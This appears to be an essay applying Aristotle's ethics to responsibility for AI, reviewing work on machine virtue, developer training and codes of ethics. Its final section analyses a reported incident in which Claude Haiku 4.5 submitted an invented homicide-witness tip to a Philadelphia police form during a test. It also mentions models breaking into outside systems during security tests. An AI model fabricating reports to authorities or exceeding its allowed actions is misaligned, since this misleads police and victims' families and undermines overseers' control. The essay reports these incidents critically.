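METR's update partly supports the authors' view of deliberation. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Aristotle's remark that the young master geometry long before they have practical wisdom. But they do little to settle who is responsible, because a person with poor judgement is still responsible for using it. The models' scores may also well rise, so the verdict on deliberation needs a basis other than skill if it is to last.

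### Being virtuous and behaving virtuously

Constantinescu and Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who has translated the *Nicomachean Ethics*, argued in 2022 that social robots, such as companions for isolated old people, can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, because a virtuous person does the right thing with the right feelings and in the right way.

Constantinescu and Crisp could have rested their argument on robots' lack of feelings. But they expected opponents to call a requirement for feelings too human-centred, so they looked only at action. They imagine a child in the path of a car. A passer-by who sees the danger might push the child clear, and so might a stone rolling down a hillside, or a robot. A robot programmed only to push children away from cars is not very different from the stone. If it has a general aim of protecting children and works out for itself what this requires,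 they allow that it acts more like the passer-by.

They then turn to the three requirements of NE II.4: knowledge, choosing the act for its own sake, and a settled character. They concede that AI may meet the requirements of knowledge and choice, now or in the near future. But they deny that it can have a settled character, which they think one can judge only over a whole life.

This is a large concession, because Aristotle says in the same chapter that knowledge matters little for virtue, while choosing the act for its own sake and having a settled character matter enormously. It also fits poorly with the test from the same year, in which Constantinescu and different co-authors judged that the app failed on both knowledge and deliberation. It is hard to see how something could choose an honest act for its own sake if it could not judge the moral significance of honesty.

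The lack of a settled character also seems a weak reason to deny that AI systems can be responsible. Once a company stops training a model, its numerical weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas a person's mood changes. The model's behaviour can still be unsteady, as a small model's was in the experiments with irrelevant emotional stories. But engineers can reduce this unsteadiness, and the larger model in those experiments was already much steadier.

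Constantinescu and Crisp's better argument is about reasons. Aristotle distinguishes a virtuous person from one who is merely self-controlled. Both return a lost wallet, but the self-controlled person has to fight the wish to keep it, while the virtuous person is glad to give it back. The situation looks and feels different to each of them. Constantinescu and Crisp think a machine that calculates the right answer has no such perceptions or feelings, however it behaves. Their case therefore relies on feelings, which they had set aside for the sake of argument. This seems right as a reading of Aristotle, but it makes their case depend on whether AI systems have experiences, a question they do not argue at length.

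The authors leave open that AI might become virtuous in the distant future. They add that a virtuous agent must be able to go wrong, so people would then also have to be ready for vicious robots. Those robots would presumably deserve blame.

### Is machine learning a kind of habituation?

The engineers Berberich and Diepold had already drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Aristotle in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018). They start from his remark that the young lack practical wisdom because they lack experience of particulars. They infer that a machine cannot be programmed with practical wisdom and has to learn it from realistic data. Machine learning improves performance through experience, just as Aristotle's learner improves her virtues through experience, and they suggest that the two processes match if the performance consists of virtuous actions.

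Their main tool is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward signal, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They propose that the signal should come from people's reactions, the system's review of its own past actions, and the example of morally excellent people. To learn from such examples, the system would use inverse reinforcement learning, which means observing someone's behavior, estimating what reward that person is pursuing, and training itself to pursue the same reward. Since Plutarch's lives of famous Greeks and Romans contain too little data, they would ask large numbers of volunteers to act out test situations. They expect volunteers who know they are being recorded to behave better than usual.

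Berberich and Diepold also see that much of practical wisdom comes before any decision. Riding a bus becomes a moral matter when an elderly woman gets on and every seat is full, and most of the skill lies in noticing her. They think a machine could learn this kind of attention too, from thanks and praise or by watching people who already have it.

Constantinescu and Crisp reply that this is mere training. They say the reward that is supposed to stand for a flourishing life is the same sort that gets a dog to adapt its behaviour.

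Taken literally, the reply would also count against human virtue, because Aristotle's own account of upbringing relies on rewards and punishments. At NE X.1 he says that people use pleasure and pain to steer the young. He cares about where this leads, as when a well-brought-up child starts out sharing her sweets to please her father and ends up enjoying sharing. A deployed model may likewise keep acting as it was trained to when nobody is rewarding it. That would not show that it enjoys doing so, and Aristotle takes enjoyment as the sign that a habit has become a virtue.

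Imitation has a related weakness. A kind doctor and a doctor who is paid to seem kind may behave identically in every recorded consultation, and a system that learns from the recordings cannot reliably tell which one it is copying. Berberich and Diepold would not be too worried by this, because they decline to discuss whether a machine's morality is real or simulated. For them a machine is moral, for all practical purposes, if the people who deal with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. That standard may be good enough for a robot on a bus, but it does not help us decide whether to blame the robot.

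### Virtues of a knife

Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, argues instead that AI systems differ so much from people that they need virtues of their own. He defines a virtue broadly, as an excellent disposition, and borrows the distinction between reliabilist and responsibilist virtues from the theory of knowledge. A reliabilist virtue, such as good eyesight or an archer's aim, is a disposition that dependably produces good results. A responsibilist virtue involves good motivation, like the honesty of someone who cares about the truth.

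Ohlhorst thinks AI systems can already have reliabilist virtues. An image generator that dependably makes attractive pictures has an aesthetic virtue. A system can also have habits that support its other skills. His example is a chatbot add-on that checks answers against Wikipedia before the chatbot gives them. He compares such virtues to those of a knife rather than those of a knight.

The comparison helps Constantinescu and colleagues' 2021 argument more than it hurts it, because a knife can be excellent but nobody blames a knife for being blunt. They had already allowed AI "a certain, though limited, level of excellence", which can include virtues of this kind. Ohlhorst seems to count them among the people who propose responsibilist virtues for AI. This is a misreading, since they want developers to have phronesis precisely because they think AI cannot have it.

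He is more open than they are about future systems. He suggests that if agency comes in degrees, a system that weighs reasons before deciding might have a modest form of responsibilist virtue. He doubted that language models qualified, because he thought they could not reason, plan or really solve problems. METR's results show that this judgement is out of date, so by his own standard the question is much more open than he thought. There is still no evidence, however, that language models have the motivation that responsibilist virtues require.

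### Functional phronesis on the road

Radu Uszkai, one of the four original authors, has since moved closer to the engineers' position. Gibea and Uszkai want cars to have functional phronesis, an ability to make driving decisions that suit the context and draw on knowledge gained from experience.

The authors distinguish a wise driver from one who is merely good. A good driver is skilled, cares about other people and follows the rules, even when they don't fit the situation. A wise driver also reads the traffic, anticipates what others will do, and adjusts to the place. In Bucharest she has to move off quickly and merge assertively. When she first drives in Thessaloniki, she notices the many scooters and mopeds and drives more gently, although the streets are just as crowded.

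Gibea and Uszkai propose to make each car a "digital duplicate" of an idealised local driver. The term usually means a partial AI copy of a real person, such as an avatar of an actor. In their proposal, people would sort driving data, label the wise behaviour, and train the car on it, with a different set of virtues for each city, such as Bucharest, Cairo or New York.

But they insist that such a car would be neither virtuous nor vicious, however it behaved. They argue that it cannot act for the right reasons, because its algorithm fixes the range of its choices and it has no experience of its situation. They are therefore suspicious of the idea that machine learning is habituation, even though they rely on something very like habituation to train the car.

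This changes the 2021 argument quite a lot. In 2021, the obstacle to phronesis was the need for practice. Now the car gets the practice but lacks an inner life. The newer position is easier to defend against progress in AI because no driving record could refute it, but no driving record could support it either.

Gibea and Uszkai describe the model for the car as an idealised version of the median driver, but the median driver may not be wise, and they don't want cars to copy a habit just because it is common. They would ask pedestrians and cyclists for their views, and copy only what is virtuous. This proposal also has a practical difficulty, because somebody has to recognise wise driving before the car can learn it. For example, a person who has only driven in Bucharest might watch a recording from Thessaloniki and label its wisest driver as timid.

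## What the argument asks of developers and their organisations

A car can learn wise driving from examples only if somebody can tell which examples are wise. So even a plan to give machines functional phronesis depends on people who have real phronesis. Constantinescu and colleagues had already stressed the practical importance of such people in 2021, because if a machine cannot answer for what it does, a great deal depends on the character of its makers.

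### Growing into a role

Retrospective responsibility means answering for what one has done, and prospective responsibility means taking on what one's role will require. Constantinescu and colleagues think the latter means becoming, now, the sort of person who will do the job well, rather than accepting a list of duties. A new engineer at a hospital can read the privacy policy in an afternoon, but she may need years of practice before she notices, without prompting, that a map of "anonymous" cases identifies a village's only patient with a rare disease. She therefore has to start practising before she needs the skill.

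*Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI* uses blame to connect responsibility for the past with responsibility for the future. People acquire virtue by exercising it, so someone who neglects it now will act badly later and, the paper argues, will then deserve blame. The same idea underlies the lawgivers' double penalties for drunken offenders, which Aristotle reports with approval. The paper also argues that only an agent who can answer for the past can take on responsibility for the future. If it is right that machines cannot answer for the past, a company cannot hand its future responsibilities over to a product.

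Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing", because it traces a bad act back to an earlier choice. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), objected that people often could not have foreseen where the earlier choice would lead. His example is Jeff, who turns himself into a jerk as a teenager and many years later is needlessly rude to employees he is laying off. The objection applies especially to AI developers, because somebody who learned machine learning in 2015 had little reason to expect that she would one day let a language model act on live websites.

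Aristotle could reply that carelessness about other people is bad in any job, and that the developer could have known this. That seems right about character in general, but less so about the particular things a new role requires her to notice, which her employer is often better placed to anticipate.

### Counsellors, stories and standards

Constantinescu and colleagues do give employers plenty to do. Their proposals are:

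- Ethical counselling throughout development and deployment. A child becomes virtuous under guidance, and the authors suspect that adults who build AI may need it constantly too.
- Education through lived experience, thought experiments, scenarios and stories, which should train the moral imagination. They want university curricula that connect technical subjects with the humanities.
- Training that fits the particular technology and local practice, since they see no universal recipe.
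- Attention to company culture. It is almost impossible to develop virtues in an immoral environment, and a narrow focus on individual developers can hide questionable business practices.
- Operational standards such as the P70xx series from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. One of these, on transparency, defines levels that an assessor can test.

The standards are a little at odds with the authors' criticism of top-down ethics. They complain that existing guidelines are often too rigid or too vague, but a standard precise enough for an assessor to test has to be fairly rigid. Their best defence is that people need to know what others will expect of them before they can prepare for a role. Aristotle's view also allows for this, since he argues at NE X.9 that good upbringing needs good laws and that adults need laws too.

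The authors argue for these measures as philosophers, and give almost no data on whether they work.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

They do cite one experiment as evidence that codes of ethics seem to make no difference. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

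All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations, many adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each, they could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. The researchers had tracked whether the students looked at the code, and excluding the two who barely looked at it did not change the results.

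One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen a code of ethics were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment has limits, most of which McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. A larger sample might have revealed a modest effect, and they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The control group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal rather than with no mention of ethics at all.

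An Aristotelian would have expected this result, because reading a page of principles once is not practice. But the result doesn't support counselling or storytelling either, because the participants received neither.

The study replicated, with software developers, research that Cleek and Leonard had done on business students in 1998, which also found no significant effect. Other experiments outside software have found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. A 2010 review by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, helps to explain these mixed results. It combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work and found that having a code made no detectable difference once the rest of the organisation was taken into account, but enforcing one did. That favours the paper's proposal about company culture over measures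 aimed at individual developers.

McNamara's team also found some incidental evidence that stories can help. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw the parallel between their own choices and notorious cases. That may be right, but the researchers did not control which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such scandals may care more about ethics to begin with.

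### Evidence on ethics training

Much of a developer's ethical work happens in routine decisions. *Character comes from practice* (Bezuidenhout and Ratti, 2024) describes data scientists preparing medical records to train an algorithm. Scanned paper records are full of gaps and slow to clean, so the team prefers records that hospitals collected digitally. But the hospitals with good digital systems tend to be in wealthy areas, so a sensible decision to save time unintentionally leaves poor patients out of the data.

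Bezuidenhout and Ratti want to teach ethics through the tasks that data scientists repeat every day, such as cleaning and labelling data. They criticise conventional courses on research conduct for making ethics look like paperwork and for dwelling on animal experiments and plagiarism, which many data scientists never encounter. A virtue takes longer to form than a course lasts, so they expect a single module to produce only "proto-virtues", preliminary abilities that may become virtues with more practice. They point out that nobody objects to a programming course because its students are not yet experts when it ends.

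Whether such training works depends on what one measures. Alison Antes and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes and found a modest overall benefit. Interactive programmes built around cases did better, as Constantinescu and her co-authors would hope. But separate seminars did better than ethics lessons inside other courses, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to make ethics part of technical work. The evaluations also relied largely on tests of reasoning and answers to written cases, and a dishonest person could do well on both.

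At least one experiment has measured whether ethics teaching changes conduct, in this case what students bought to eat. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned philosophy students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. In the group that had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. So a short class can change what people do. But developers have less freedom to act on what they learn than students choosing a meal, since a developer who wants to delay a launch has to persuade her manager.

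### What good developers cannot guarantee

Constantinescu and colleagues admit that even if the training works, the machine may still do something terrible. AI systems learn from data and sometimes behave like "moral black boxes", so nobody can promise that every decision will be ethical, however virtuous the developers and their company become. This admission contradicts the paper's earlier claim that human supervision of a system's learning is "a guarantee" that its decisions are responsible, and it is the more believable of the two.

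They reply that rejecting a workable improvement because it falls short of an ideal would be a "Nirvana fallacy", a term coined by the economist Harold Demsetz for comparing real institutions with imaginary perfect ones. The reply is fair but incomplete. By their own standard, they should compare ethical training with other things a company could buy for the same money, such as outside inspections or better monitoring. They don't attempt this comparison, and there is too little evidence on training to make it.

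The reply also leaves part of the responsibility gap open. Virtuous engineers would have warned people in the office tower about its learning lift and perhaps fitted an override button, so fewer executives would have got stuck. But if the lift still strands someone in a way that no careful person could have foreseen, nobody is to blame. The engineers' virtue may even make the remaining gap more visible, since nobody can blame the accident on carelessness.

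In Nicomachean Ethics V.8, Aristotle distinguishes misfortunes, which are harms contrary to reasonable expectation, from mistakes, which are harms that someone could have expected but caused without malice. He accepts that some harms are misfortunes, though people who suffer them may still feel that somebody owes them something.

In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can be morally answerable for a harm without having been at fault, much as the law sometimes makes people liable without fault. Someone who is answerable owes others a response, such as an explanation, but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own makes the idea plausible. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would think badly of him if he drove on to his next delivery without a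 word. Similarly, Aristotle distinguishes at NE III.1 between a person who regrets what he did in ignorance and one who doesn't.

Under Kiener's proposal, a company cannot avoid answering for an accident by showing that its AI model was unpredictable. But it could answer for every accident in a well-written statement and change nothing. The proposal also leaves the responsibility gap open if the gap is about blame, and it doesn't yet specify which of the many people involved should answer. It seems best to use it alongside the Aristotelian account, which covers the years before an accident. A team that knows it will have to explain whatever its system does has a good reason to keep proper logs.

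### AI as a tool

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that people should see AI systems as assistive, interactive tools rather than as autonomous agents equal to humans. They think the view closest to Aristotle's may be that of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who describes robots as slaves that people own and use. Aristotle himself connected tools and slaves in the *Politics* (I.4), where he imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and remarks that masters would then not need slaves.

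The comparison is troubling because Aristotle was defending slavery. *Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that if an AI system ever became a full moral agent, people would have to ask whether they may make it serve them.

The tool view also leaves open whether the maker, the seller or the user is to blame, though it rules out blaming the machine. Matthias's lift was a tool too, and the problem was that it had changed since it left the factory. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent that picks its own steps can act unattended, so in practice it needs the kind of supervision one gives a new employee, whatever its moral status.

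### Users who stop practising

AI also changes the people who use it. In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about the small decisions that people hand over to software, such as whom to lend money to or where to send police patrols. If Aristotle is right, people acquire practical wisdom by making many ordinary judgements. AI saves time by making those judgements for them, but they then get less practice and may eventually lose the ability. A bank manager who has spent ten years approving loans by score has had little practice judging borrowers, so he will be poorly prepared to step in when a score is absurd.

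There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that points out growths. Experienced doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Spotting growths also belongs to techne, and moral judgement may hold up better because people also practise it outside work, with their families and friends.

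Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai, two of whom are among the four original authors, propose a remedy in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* (2024), which discusses programs that give moral advice. They argue that merely telling people what to do does not improve their motivation, whereas inspiring them can, so designers should build "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines". The app that told Adam what to do about his comatose father was an authority machine. An inspiring one might have told him how another family faced the same decision, or asked him to recall a time when his father had to choose for somebody else, and then left him to decide.

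This remedy fits Aristotle well, since his learners improve by following good examples, but it has two weaknesses. First, Adam is exhausted and wants an answer, and if one company's app doesn't give him one, he can get it from another's. Second, the remedy covers only people who ask for advice. Eisikovits and Feldman also worry about the bank manager, who never asks the software anything and whose employer bought it so that he would have less to decide.

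### The false tip in Philadelphia

The whole account can be applied to a concrete case, an incident from July 2026. The paper appeared five years earlier, so this application extends its argument and is not part of the original.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, the model filled in and submitted the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded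 it to the police.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data, or send anything that could do damage. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields empty, so it literally complied with the ban on personal data while inventing a witness to a murder. The case illustrates well what Constantinescu and her co-authors say about rules.

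In Aristotle's terms, the tip looks more like a mistake than a misfortune, because someone could reasonably have expected harm of this general kind, even though nobody could have predicted that this model would send this tip. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently thought about what a model might do on a live website, since they banned purchases. Websites are also full of forms, and a person usually reads what is submitted. An ethical counsellor might have caught the problem by asking who would read the forms, and so might an engineer with no special training who had once worked on a helpline.

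Several people could have prevented it, including whoever decided to run the test on live pages rather than saved copies. How much blame each deserves depends on facts that only Anthropic has, such as whether anyone raised the problem and how much time they had. The model is hard to blame, because Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it mistook a real form for an exercise.

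The failure to detect the tip looks worse. Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable, and almost all of it came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had been searching for other break-ins after its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reported that the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. If the Philadelphia run was among those transcripts, the search could easily have missed it, since filling in a public form is not a break-in. Deciding what to search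 for takes judgement about what matters to people outside the company. A scale that ranks incidents by security risk does not account for the "real victims, grieving families" the police spoke of.

Under strict answerability, Anthropic owed the police an explanation even if every employee had been careful. It gave one to them and then to the public, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company judged that the cases in that report had "minimal real-world impact". Most of the details come from Anthropic, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Bot Mutiny reported that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

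Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This will probably do more to prevent another false tip from a test than any amount of character education, because it works even when the researcher is tired or careless. But it cannot protect people from agents that customers run on the live web. PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for developers, reports in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.
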